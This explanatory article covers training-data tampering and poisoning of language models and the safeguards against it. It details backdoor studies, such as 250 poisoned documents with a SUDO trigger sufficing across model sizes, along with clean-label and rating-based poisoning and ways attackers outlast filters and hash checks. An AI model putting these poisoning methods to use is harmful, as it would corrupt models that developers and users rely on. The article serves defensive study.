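# Safeguards that limit training data tampering in machine learning, and the risks they leave

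## How training data can be changed, and why small changes matter

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples. A spam filter learns from emails that people have sorted into spam and ordinary mail. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous number of documents, many from the public web. Anyone who can change those examples can change what the model does without changing its code.

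Training data tampering, or training data modification, is a deliberate, unauthorised addition, deletion or change that makes the data a model learns from differ from what its developer meant to use. Data poisoning is placing or altering training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. The two overlap heavily, but poisoning also includes material that was harmful when published and never altered. For example, a web page written to mislead a model is poisoned even if every copy matches the original. Developers try to limit both with access rules, cryptographic checks, choice of sources, filters, training methods that reduce the effect of a few bad examples, and audits of the finished model. Each of these safeguards works at only some points on the path from source to model.

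### From source to model

Suppose a company wants to build a chatbot from text on websites it does not run. Authors and site owners can add, edit or delete pages, and so can anyone who breaks into a site. Ordinary visitors can also plant text through public discussion sections, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues demonstrate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026).

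A crawler, a program that downloads pages one after another, then copies the sites. This gives the company, or an outside organisation whose crawl the company downloads, a snapshot, which is a fixed copy of a changing source taken at one time. The crawl's operators can leave out sites, add their own files or edit the downloaded pages, and people who use the data later have usually not seen the originals.

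Some training data needs labels. For a chatbot, these are mostly judgements by contractors, who write example answers or mark which of two answers is better. A dishonest contractor can change the labels without changing the text. One experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase.

Cleaning scripts remove duplicates, spam, broken text and whatever else the company does not want. The main danger is that someone could use them to delete data that should stay. For example, an engineer could add a rule that drops every page critical of some product. This would change what the model learns about the product, and nothing in the finished dataset would show that the pages had been removed.

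The dataset then sits in storage, sometimes for months. Anyone with permission to write to that storage, or with a stolen password from someone who has it, can add, delete or edit files. To detect edits, developers can use a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same one.

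Training data can be changed even when the stored files are intact. Loading code reads the files, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), shuffles the result and groups it into batches. Anyone who can edit this code, or a library it depends on, can make it skip files, repeat them or substitute others. During training, staff with access to the running job can point it to a different list of files after a restart.

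The last stage is fine-tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. A different company may do this years later, with data from its own customers or contractors. This dataset has thousands of examples rather than billions of documents, and an attacker can tamper with it in all the same ways as the earlier data.

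### Tampering, honest error and drift

Most wrong data comes from honest errors, such as a tired labeller clicking the wrong button or a script mangling every accented letter. Data drift, which can affect even accurate data, happens when the source or the world changes over time, so that newer data no longer resembles the older data or the inputs that the model will meet. For example, slang changes, a medicine gets a new name, or a forum's membership turns over.

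Tampering differs from accidental error and drift in its intent, which rarely shows in the data. A thousand identical wrong labels could come from a careless contractor or a bribed one. But careless mistakes tend to scatter and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses examples whose effects add up. Estimates of how much random error a model can tolerate are therefore a poor guide to how much tampering it can tolerate. Drift also causes false alarms, because a detector that flags new data whenever it looks unlike old data will flag a change in fashion as well as an attack.

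### What an attacker may want

The crudest aim is general degradation, a model that is worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured it by training pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupt. They compared the models' perplexity on clean text, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next (lower is better). If ε is the corrupt share of the data, the relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

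Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C · ε^a

Under standard smoothness assumptions, damage would grow with the square of the corrupt share of the training data (a = 2), so halving that share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and length of training. The corrupt share is the natural quantity to consider when the aim is to lower a model's overall quality, and Halder and colleagues needed larger shares than those used in experiments on hidden behaviours. Damage on that scale is also hard to hide, because any ordinary test of quality can detect it.

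An attacker may instead want the model to make one specific mistake, such as giving a wrong answer about one person or misclassifying one photograph. The model works normally on everything else. Average test scores barely change, because the developer's test set is unlikely to contain the targeted input.

A backdoor is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters or an everyday phrase. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes fine-tuning a model on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, about 90 examples, made the backdoor work on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger and almost none without it. A developer who does not know the trigger has little reason to type it, so ordinary testing may miss the backdoor.

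Human reviewers can catch crude poison in training data, but they can miss "clean-label" examples, which look correct to a human reader. For example, an attacker takes a photo of a dog, labels it "dog", and alters its pixels by amounts too small to see, so that the model's internal representation of it lies close to that of a particular cat photo. A reviewer sees a correctly labelled dog and approves it, but after training, the model may classify that cat as a dog. Attackers can also hide poison in text. Bouaziz and colleagues have shown that an attacker can implant a backdoor without the trigger ever appearing explicitly in the training text.

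### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute, with colleagues at Oxford and ETH Zurich, published evidence that a larger training set protects a language model against backdoors less than researchers had thought. Researchers used to measure the amount of poisoned text needed for a backdoor as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, in experiments from 2024, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of it. For a large model, even that share is an enormous volume of text, which suggested that scale gave some protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text.

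The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. This ratio is called "Chinchilla-optimal" after earlier work on how best to use a fixed amount of computing power. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double the standard amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained every combination with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

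Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until it sees the trigger, then produces gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during the main training run, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be measured only after a model has learned to refuse them. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

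The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no harder to poison.

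Souly and colleagues then varied the share of poisoned data more widely, from 0.1% to 5%. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across these shares, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had already seen. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model then takes fewer separate learning steps on them. A poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard tests, so ordinary tests of its abilities would not have revealed the poisoning.

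Fine-tuning gave much the same picture. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo the switch to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. All three datasets gave a success rate above 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. For the Llama runs they fitted a formula in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

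success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

If the fitted formula is right, an attacker would need three or four more poisoned examples when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The paper cautions that other formulas could fit the same points, so the curve's flatness is more reliable than its exact shape.

The order of the training data and the learning rate mattered far more than dilution. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the clean data that followed mostly removed the backdoor. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly. Lowering the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success in GPT-3.5-turbo from 20 to 90.

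### What the study did not test

The most important gap is that Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors would survive the rounds of realistic fine-tuning that a raw model goes through before anyone uses it. In a small simulation of that process, they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%, though not to zero.

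The team also added the poisoned documents to the training data directly, so none had to get past a crawler, a filter or a person. They trained no model with more than 13 billion parameters, or on more than twice the standard amount of text. Gibberish is also simple to learn, and the team left open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples.

The amount of poisoned data seems to affect whether a backdoor survives later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2025 study, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent, which carries out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command. With 250 poisoned documents, the fully trained agent never did so in any of five runs. When poison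 made up 0.1% of the original training text, the backdoor survived all the later training. With one type of trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With another type, it did so on 10.5%.

It is unclear whether the success of this harder attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. With the second type of trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in three models of increasing size, each trained on a larger corpus than the last. Hu and colleagues could run each only once, and the results are too erratic to support either explanation.

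A different kind of attack also supports the view that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the dataset grows. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), where the poison makes a model reveal its own fine-tuning data, 100 poisoned examples stayed about as effective when the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, though this is only a fourfold range. Some attacks depend instead on the share of the data that is poisoned, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* (2026). *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a fine-tuning set-up in which adding clean data can even strengthen the poison. The type of clean data matters, however, and the poison had no effect when only general instruction data was added.

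The figure of 250 poisoned documents is for one simple behaviour under one set of conditions, and other backdoors or models may need a different number. There is stronger evidence that adding clean data did not raise the number needed, at least for simple triggers.

### Count, share and residual risk

Let N be the number of documents in a corpus and k the number that an attacker must plant. If an attack needs a fixed share p of the corpus, then k = pN, and doubling the corpus doubles k. At 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the attacker needs 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the 2025 study. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, k stays at 250 however large N is, and adding clean data gives no protection. Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the study, say in a short summary with the same title that attackers may not need to control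 a percentage of the data at all.

A larger training set can even help the attacker. Suppose one in every million web pages comes from the same hostile source. A crawl of 100 million pages would pick up about 100 of them, which was too few for the attack to work in the gibberish experiment. A crawl of a billion pages would pick up about 1,000.

A safeguard can work as designed and still let an attack succeed. If a filter reliably removes nine out of every ten poisoned documents, an attacker who gets 2,500 into the crawl still has 250 in the training set, enough to plant a backdoor that needs 250 documents. The risk that remains when a safeguard is working as designed is called residual risk.

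## Avoiding corrupted data and preventing corruption are different things

Suppose a company learns that someone is planting false statements in an online encyclopedia that it uses for training. It could avoid the corrupted data by no longer using the encyclopedia, or it could prevent corruption by helping the editors lock the affected pages. Either choice may keep the false statements out of its own model. But if the company only stops using the encyclopedia, the attacker can carry on, and the next company to download it will get the false statements.

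### Four working definitions

Published usage varies, so these are working definitions, not standard ones.

Avoidance means choosing the sources, timing or quantity of data so that corrupted data is less likely to get in, without stopping anyone from corrupting it. For example, a developer who leaves out public comment sections avoids whatever visitors may have planted there, but those visitors can move to pages that the developer does use. Avoidance also protects only the people who practise it.

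Prevention means blocking a specific attacker from changing the data at a specific point in the pipeline, under stated assumptions. For example, if only two engineers can write to the storage that holds a dataset, an outsider without their passwords cannot edit the files there, but either engineer still can. The restriction benefits everyone who trains on that copy.

Detection means finding out, before or after training, that someone has changed the data or that the data is harmful. It helps only if someone then deletes the bad examples or retrains the model. A detector can also miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

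Tolerance means training so that a limited number of changed examples can have only a limited effect on the model. For example, a developer might train several models on separate parts of the data and take the majority answer, so that a few bad examples can change only a few votes. The developer doesn't need to know which examples are bad, but the protection ends if there are more of them than the method allows for.

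A safeguard counts as tolerance only if it limits the effect of corrupted data, and adding clean data does not always do so. The US National Security Agency recommends adding clean data, among other measures, in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance it wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The clean data is meant to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. But in the 250-document study, extra clean text made models no harder to poison.

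### How other vocabularies divide the ground

Computer engineers have older terms for handling faults, whether accidental or malicious. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) lists four means of making a system dependable and secure. Fault prevention stops faults from occurring or entering the system. Fault tolerance keeps the system working correctly despite faults. Fault removal reduces their number and severity. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults there are, how many will occur and what their effects are likely to be.

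In this vocabulary, a fault is the cause of an error, and an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. In training, a poisoned document is a fault, and the backdoor it leaves in the model is an error. The failure occurs when the trigger appears and the model misbehaves.

Avižienis and colleagues use "tolerance" in much the same sense as the working definitions. They don't list detection as a separate category because they treat it as a step in other tasks. Fault tolerance starts with detecting an error, and fault removal starts with checking whether the system has the properties it should, then moves to diagnosis and correction. Forecasting is close to estimating residual risk.

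The vocabularies differ most on prevention. For Avižienis and colleagues, prevention includes keeping faults from getting into a system. If the system is one company's training pipeline, dropping a hostile website and locking a website against hostile editors both do this, so there is no reason to separate them. Avižienis and colleagues also use the term "fault avoidance", but in a different sense, to mean prevention and removal together, the attempt to build a system with no faults. They add that people can rarely if ever fully reach any of the four goals.

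Risk managers classify decisions instead of faults. The first edition of ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard on risk management, lists seven ways to treat a risk (*Risk management*, 2009). An organisation can avoid the risk by not starting or continuing the activity that creates it, take on more of it to pursue an opportunity, remove its source, change its likelihood, change its consequences, share it with someone else, or knowingly retain it. *Risk Treatment and Security Controls* attributes a shorter list of four (modify, retain, avoid, share) to a different standard, ISO/IEC 27005.

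The 2009 list defines avoidance more strictly than the working definition does. Under it, a developer worried about poisoned web pages would have to give up training on web pages altogether. Picking a better-run website and locking a storage server both only change the likelihood of harm, so they fall under the same heading. "Risk prevention" is a much looser term, which ISO mentions as one of several names people use for any treatment of a risk with bad consequences.

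Some of these treatments do not change the data. Insurance might pay for the damage a poisoned model does, but the model is still poisoned. ISO notes that residual risk can include unidentified risks. The current edition, *Risk management* (2018), also cautions that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect.

Research on poisoning also divides defences by timing. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) say that passive defences repair the damage after an attack and active defences prevent it, a distinction they credit to earlier work. They class their own tool as active. It uses an existing model to turn each image into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier then sorts the images into normal and poisoned. In one test on 1,000 images, half of them altered by a single method, the best classifier correctly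 sorted every image held back for testing.

That is a strong result against one method of alteration. Under the working definitions, the tool is a detector. It keeps poisoned images out of training only when it flags them and someone removes them, and it does not stop anyone from altering an image or putting it online.

None of these schemes separates avoiding corrupted training data from preventing its corruption. The table applies the schemes to five safeguards. The classifications are interpretations, since none of the sources covers all five.

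| Safeguard | Working term | Avižienis and colleagues | ISO, 2009 list | Gupta and Passerone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out a website that strangers can edit | Avoidance | Fault prevention | Change the likelihood | Active |
| Lock the stored dataset against outsiders | Prevention | Fault prevention | Change the likelihood | Active |
| Find poisoned examples before training and delete them | Detection, then removal | Fault removal | Change the likelihood | Active |
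| Limit how much a few examples can affect the model | Tolerance | Fault tolerance | Change the consequences | Active |
| Find a backdoor in the finished model and retrain | Detection, then repair | Fault removal | Change the consequences | Passive |

Every scheme except the working one gives the same label to leaving out the website and locking the dataset. That may be good enough for a company that cares only about its own next model. The difference matters more to anyone else who uses the same source, and to anyone trying to work out what the attacker can do next.

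### What a claim of prevention has to name

A claim to prevent tampering is complete only if it specifies which changes are prevented, at what point in the pipeline, against which attacker and under what assumptions. For example, "We protect our training data with hashes" is incomplete because it specifies only the tool.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. Each developer who uses such a dataset downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the maintainers made the list. In the meantime some of the domains expire, and anyone who buys one can put different images at the old addresses. The researchers propose that the maintainers publish a hash of each original image and that the downloading software discard any image that does not match its hash.

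Checking each image against its hash during download keeps replaced images out of the developer's copy of the dataset. This protects against an outsider with little money or skill who controls a few of the listed image addresses, has no inside help and cannot edit the list or its captions. It works only if the maintainers computed the hashes before any attack, nobody has tampered with the list since, and the downloading software actually checks the hashes.

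That last assumption often failed. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already came with hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found that only one per dataset could verify the hashes, so anyone who used one of the other ten scripts got no protection from them.

Writing out the assumptions can also narrow a claim. In their introduction, Carlini and colleagues write that changes to the timing of snapshots prevent attacks in which someone edits a Wikipedia page just before the site copies it. Later they write that these changes make the attack harder but "cannot prevent it entirely". The narrower claim is the one to rely on, because the proposals depend on moderators finding a bad edit within a certain time, and an attacker can choose quiet articles, or languages with few moderators, where that takes longer.

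Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of gap a lack of "fault assumption coverage", meaning that the faults that occur differ from the ones the designers assumed. A complete claim therefore gives a first list of the residual risks. For the image hashes, these include a dishonest maintainer, a false caption and an image that was already harmful when the maintainers first found it.

### Four hard cases

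Suppose a downloader finds that an image no longer matches its hash and discards it. This does not prevent tampering at the web page, where every visitor now sees the attacker's image. But because the downloader detects the replacement and discards every mismatch, it prevents the attacker's image from entering the training set. A filter that misses some poisoned documents does not prevent corruption in this sense, because the documents it misses can still enter the training set.

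The hash check prevents attackers from replacing images, but they can still tamper with the training data by deleting images from it. Anyone who controls an image's web address can take the image down, or alter a single pixel so that it fails the check and the software discards it. In either case, the check cannot recover the original. Someone who bought enough of the right domains could therefore remove many of a model's training images of one subject without adding any new ones.

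Routine website maintenance causes the same loss on a much larger scale. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of captioned images, with the images at the same addresses in 2023. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million and left a third of the dataset. Resizing an image or saving it in another format is enough to change its hash, so a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack.

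A developer who trains only on a corpus collected before an attack began avoids the corrupted data without preventing the corruption. The attacker can go on planting poisoned pages, and only that corpus is protected. It is hard to know when an attack began, because the attacker has no reason to announce it and the first poisoned page may be much older than the first one anyone notices.

A list of web addresses from before the attack gives no protection if the developer downloads the content today. Carlini and colleagues found that older lists were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The developer needs the text or images themselves, saved before the attack. Choosing that early copy avoids the corrupted data, but someone must also have prevented changes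 to the copy in storage since then.

An archive that nobody can change can preserve corrupted data permanently. Suppose someone makes a malicious edit to an encyclopedia page, the archive copies the page a minute later, and a moderator then reverts the edit. The archive still holds the malicious version. It prevents tampering in storage, as its operators intended, but this tampering happened earlier, at the source, and now the operators can't repair the archived copy. They can publish a corrected one, but every developer then has to hear about it and switch.

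*AI Data Security* recommends that developers keep training data in a signed database that accepts only additions, where feasible. It acknowledges that developers may need to delete older material that is no longer relevant. The need to remove a malicious edit discovered late is a better reason to allow deletions, as long as the developer records who made each deletion and why.

The last case is a site owner who publishes false data on their own pages. The owner has the right to edit those pages, the crawler copies them exactly, and nobody changes the copy afterwards. If the owner did this to make models misbehave, it is data poisoning but not tampering. The NSA and its partners also count deliberately inserting false or misleading information into training data as a form of poisoning.

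Prevention cannot help here because there is no unauthorised change to block. The developer can instead avoid the site, check its claims against other sources, or train the model so that no single site has much influence. Carlini et al. and the agencies both suggest trusting an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many different websites. This makes the attack more expensive, but someone who owns enough websites could still carry it out.

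The buyer of an expired domain is also publishing on their own site, and may have just as much right to do so. But the dataset's maintainers had already recorded what was at that address, and developers chose the dataset intending to use that content. Replacing the image therefore tampers with the training data, even if the buyer breaks no rule about who may edit a web page.

### From "unmodified" to "safe"

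Someone who has checked every hash may conclude that nobody has modified the data and that it is therefore safe to train on. With its hidden premises filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody has changed the data since a certain moment.
2. At that moment, the data contained nothing that would make a model misbehave.
3. Data that was harmless at that moment, and that nobody has changed since, is harmless now.
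4. Therefore, the data is harmless to train on.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Hashes can support premise 1, as long as the original hashes are genuine. Premise 3 is mostly sound, although it depends on what the model is for. A correct list of drug doses can become dangerous when the medical advice changes, even if the file stays the same.

Premise 2 fails. The archive's copy of the encyclopedia page was already bad when the archive made it, and the site owner's data was false when it first went online. Premise 1 is true in both cases. It can also be true of the "clean-label" dog photo, whose pixels had already been altered when the reviewer approved it. A perfect hash check would then guarantee that the model learns from exactly the data the attacker prepared.

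The argument is more persuasive than it should be because "integrity" has two meanings, which the NSA and its partners quote from a US intelligence glossary. In general, it is the degree to which people can trust data because of its origin and history and because it obeys the relevant rules. For data in transit, it is the degree to which nobody has unexpectedly changed the data. Avižienis and colleagues define integrity as the absence of improper alterations, which is close to this second, narrower meaning. A developer can prove that data did not change unexpectedly in transit and then, without noticing the difference, claim that the data is trustworthy in general.

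Records of origin do not support premise 2 either. The agencies recommend content credentials, which are signed metadata about who made a file and how they edited it, but they also quote a warning that these do not let anyone determine whether the content is "true". False data from the site owner could therefore carry a valid credential that correctly identifies the owner.

Somebody has to examine the data itself to support premise 2. The agencies want curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it, which is nearly the wording of premise 2. The reliability of that certificate depends on the inspection behind it, and the agencies call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" for which they cannot yet prescribe precise methods. They also advise developers to consider requiring a formal certification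 from data providers, but this covers only *known* compromised data, so a provider could honestly sign it for a dataset containing 250 poisoned documents that nobody had found.

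## Limiting who can change the data

Checking that a dataset is clean gives little protection if many people can edit it afterwards. Access control limits which people and programs can read or change a file. It helps prevent tampering by reducing the number of people who could do it. That number can't reach zero, because someone has to collect, clean and label the data.

### Fewer writers, in fewer places

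Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access that their work requires. An engineer who trains models needs to read the dataset but rarely to edit it. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit that works on software security, recommends least privilege for training data. It also recommends separate storage areas for outside data, data that engineers are still processing, and training data. Each area has its own access list, so the developer can restrict access to the training area most strictly.

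The most useful boundary is between raw and approved data. Raw data is whatever the crawler or supplier delivered, and many people and scripts handle it. Approved data is what a named person has accepted for training. If the training job reads only from the approved area, and only one controlled process can write there, someone who breaks into the crawler's storage can't change files that the developer has already approved. They can still edit raw files that are waiting for approval, and those edits can reach training if nobody notices them.

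Programs need access limits too, because a library that opens image files runs with the permissions of whoever started it. If that person can change the dataset, a malicious update to the library can too. OWASP lists outside software running in the development environment as a route to poisoning. Running the library under a read-only account protects the stored files, but the library could still pass altered images to the model as it loads them.

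### Biba, Clark and Wilson

These ideas are much older than large training sets. In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation, a US research contractor, gave every file, user and program an integrity level, a rank for how far others can trust it. If I(s) is the level of a user or program and I(o) the level of a file, his strict policy has two main rules:

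s may change o only if I(s) ≥ I(o)

s may read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s)

The rule on changes stops a low-ranked crawler from editing high-ranked approved data. The rule on reading stops a trusted program from taking in untrusted material and passing it on as trusted. Biba also described a looser "low-water mark" policy, under which a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. A cleaning script that opened a web page could then no longer write to the approved dataset.

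Either policy, applied literally, makes it impossible to train on web text, because that text starts with a low rank. Someone has to promote it before it can be used for training.

David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, an accountant, dealt with promotion directly in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They took their model from bookkeeping. In a "well-formed transaction", users can change protected data only through approved programs that take it from one valid state to another and log the changes. A program that receives outside input must either convert it into valid data or reject it. For a training set, this means that an import program reads the raw documents, checks them, and writes those that pass to the approved files, which nobody edits by hand.

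Their other principle is separation of duty, which means splitting a task so that no one can complete it alone. In a company's purchasing department, one employee authorises an order, another records that the goods arrived, and another authorises payment. Clark and Wilson also applied this to software, requiring that anyone who certifies a program be unable to run it on the protected data. To make conspiracy harder, they suggested choosing the people for a task at random, so that conspirators would work together only by chance.

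The analogy with accounting is weaker for checking validity. An accounting program can test whether the books balance. An import program can test whether a document is readable and comes from a permitted source, but there is no comparable test for whether the document will help to implant a backdoor. Clark and Wilson's rules therefore work well for controlling who changes the data and how, but they are a poor guarantee that the result is harmless.

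### Approval, write-once storage and logs

Two-person approval applies separation of duty to each change. One person proposes the change, another reviews it, and the storage system blocks it unless both have agreed. This stops a lone insider or a thief with one stolen password. It works best for small changes. For example, a reviewer can read a 20-line cleaning rule and ask why it drops every page critical of one product.

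Bulk data is harder to approve. If an attacker plants 250 poisoned documents in a delivery of a million, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has only about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one of them, and may not recognise it. The second signature is therefore evidence of where the delivery came from and little else.

Write-once storage keeps a saved file from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. If administrators cannot switch this protection off, nobody can change the file after approval, including the people who approved it. They can still add a new version and point the training job at it, so developers also sign approved versions. The NSA and its partners advise storing a resized or cropped image as a new entry with a note of the change, which works with write-once storage because the original stays in place.

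An append-only log records who changed what and when, and accepts new entries but no edits to old ones. It doesn't block changes to the data, and its main use is in investigating them afterwards. If an investigator learns in June that someone stole a password in March, the log can be used to list every file the thief changed. The NSA and its partners describe the aim as ensuring that no single party can "undetectably manipulate the data". This requires that the people whose actions are recorded can't tamper with the log, and that somebody reads it. OWASP suggests watching for suspicious changes, such as those made outside office hours. This is more likely to catch an intruder in another time zone than an employee who tampers with data during the working day.

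### What a shorter list is worth

Suppose that 40 people can write to a dataset, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of being compromised, whether by theft of their password, by bribery or by their own choice. These numbers are only illustrative. If the compromises are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 18.2%

Cutting the list to 5 people reduces it to 1 − 0.995^5, or about 2.5%. If every change also needs two of those five, an attacker needs at least two compromised people:

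1 − 0.995^5 − 5 × 0.005 × 0.995^4 ≈ 0.025%

That is about one year in 4,000, roughly 700 times better than the starting point. The real gain from two-person approval could be slightly larger, because the two compromises would have to overlap in time, not just fall in the same year.

The last figure depends heavily on independence, which ordinary office habits can undermine. Suppose that, for convenience during a past emergency, the five people began sharing an administrator account that can approve its own changes. Anyone who compromises one of the five can then change the data without a second person's approval, and the risk goes back to 2.5%. Even if only a single careful administrator holds the account, with the same 0.5% yearly risk, the total is about 0.52%, which is 21 times the figure for two-person approval without the account.

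Approving changes without reading them has a similar effect. If reviewers do this for one change in ten, a single compromised writer has a 10% chance of success with one attempt, which raises the yearly risk from 0.025% to about 0.27%. If the writer can try ten times without arousing suspicion, the yearly risk rises to about 1.6%, and most of the benefit of requiring a second person is lost.

The five people may also share a weakness. They might use the same password manager, install the same software update or obey the same boss. If a common cause has a 0.1% yearly chance of compromising all five, the yearly risk can't fall below 0.1%, however careful each person is. Different kinds of safeguard can also fail together because of a shared cause. A developer who wants to benefit from a short list should therefore spend less effort on cutting it from five people to four, and more on finding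 accounts that can bypass the approval.

### Insiders and contractors

The main remaining risk is that someone authorised to change the data will tamper with it, because the system is designed to accept their changes. The NSA and its partners tell developers to protect data against insiders from the moment they ingest it.

One well-known insider case may not have involved tampering with data. In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern on its commercial technology team. According to the company's statement, translated in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, he "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. That wording could cover changes to data, code or the models themselves.

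Lv's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* reports that the ByteDance intern used malicious code. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* describes an audio recording, posted on an anonymous web page, in which he allegedly admitted uploading it. An anonymous recording is weak evidence, and these reports do not establish that he altered any training data. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports that ByteDance called claims of 8,000 affected processors and millions of dollars in losses exaggerated.

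If the reports that the intern tampered with code are right, even a completely locked dataset would not have stopped him. Training code needs the same two-person approval as the data, and an intern's account should not be able to interfere with other people's training runs.

Labelling contractors are harder to restrict, because changing the data is their job. In the fine-tuning experiment with 4,500 refusals, about 90 poisoned refusals were enough for a backdoor. If 50 contractors wrote equal shares of the 4,500, one dishonest contractor could carry out the whole attack within their own share of 90.

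Least privilege still helps a little. A contractor's account can be limited to the examples assigned to that contractor, with no way to choose them or change them after submission. Giving the same example to two contractors who don't know each other helps more, since a false label then produces a disagreement to investigate. But this roughly doubles the cost of labelling, and it works better for judgements with a clear right answer than for matters of taste, on which honest people often disagree.

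### Users whose ratings feed training

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some developers use the ratings for further training. This gives strangers a limited way to change the training data. They choose the question and the rating, but the model writes the answer.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection that restriction gives. Their simulated attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then rates the false one up and the true one down. Although the model writes the answer, the attacker has in effect decided what it will be. The team fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated examples, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public set of ordinary ratings. In the main experiments they used KTO, a training method that learns from separate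 good and bad ratings.

One false claim was that a made-up animal called a "wag" exists. Before the attack, the model chose false claims of this kind 5% of the time in a test with two options. After the attack, it chose them 51% of the time, or 65% when the attacker had also included the target question in the prompt. Random guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version of the attack seems to have left the model unsure, and only the stronger version made it clearly favor the false claims.

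In another version of the experiment, the attacker could write training examples directly. The model then chose the false claim 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of answers to open questions such as "What is a wag?". When the attacker could only submit ratings, the attack on open questions failed in datasets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it worked in 16% of answers. For invented facts, preventing users from writing answers made the attack much weaker, at least on open questions, the setting closest to ordinary use.

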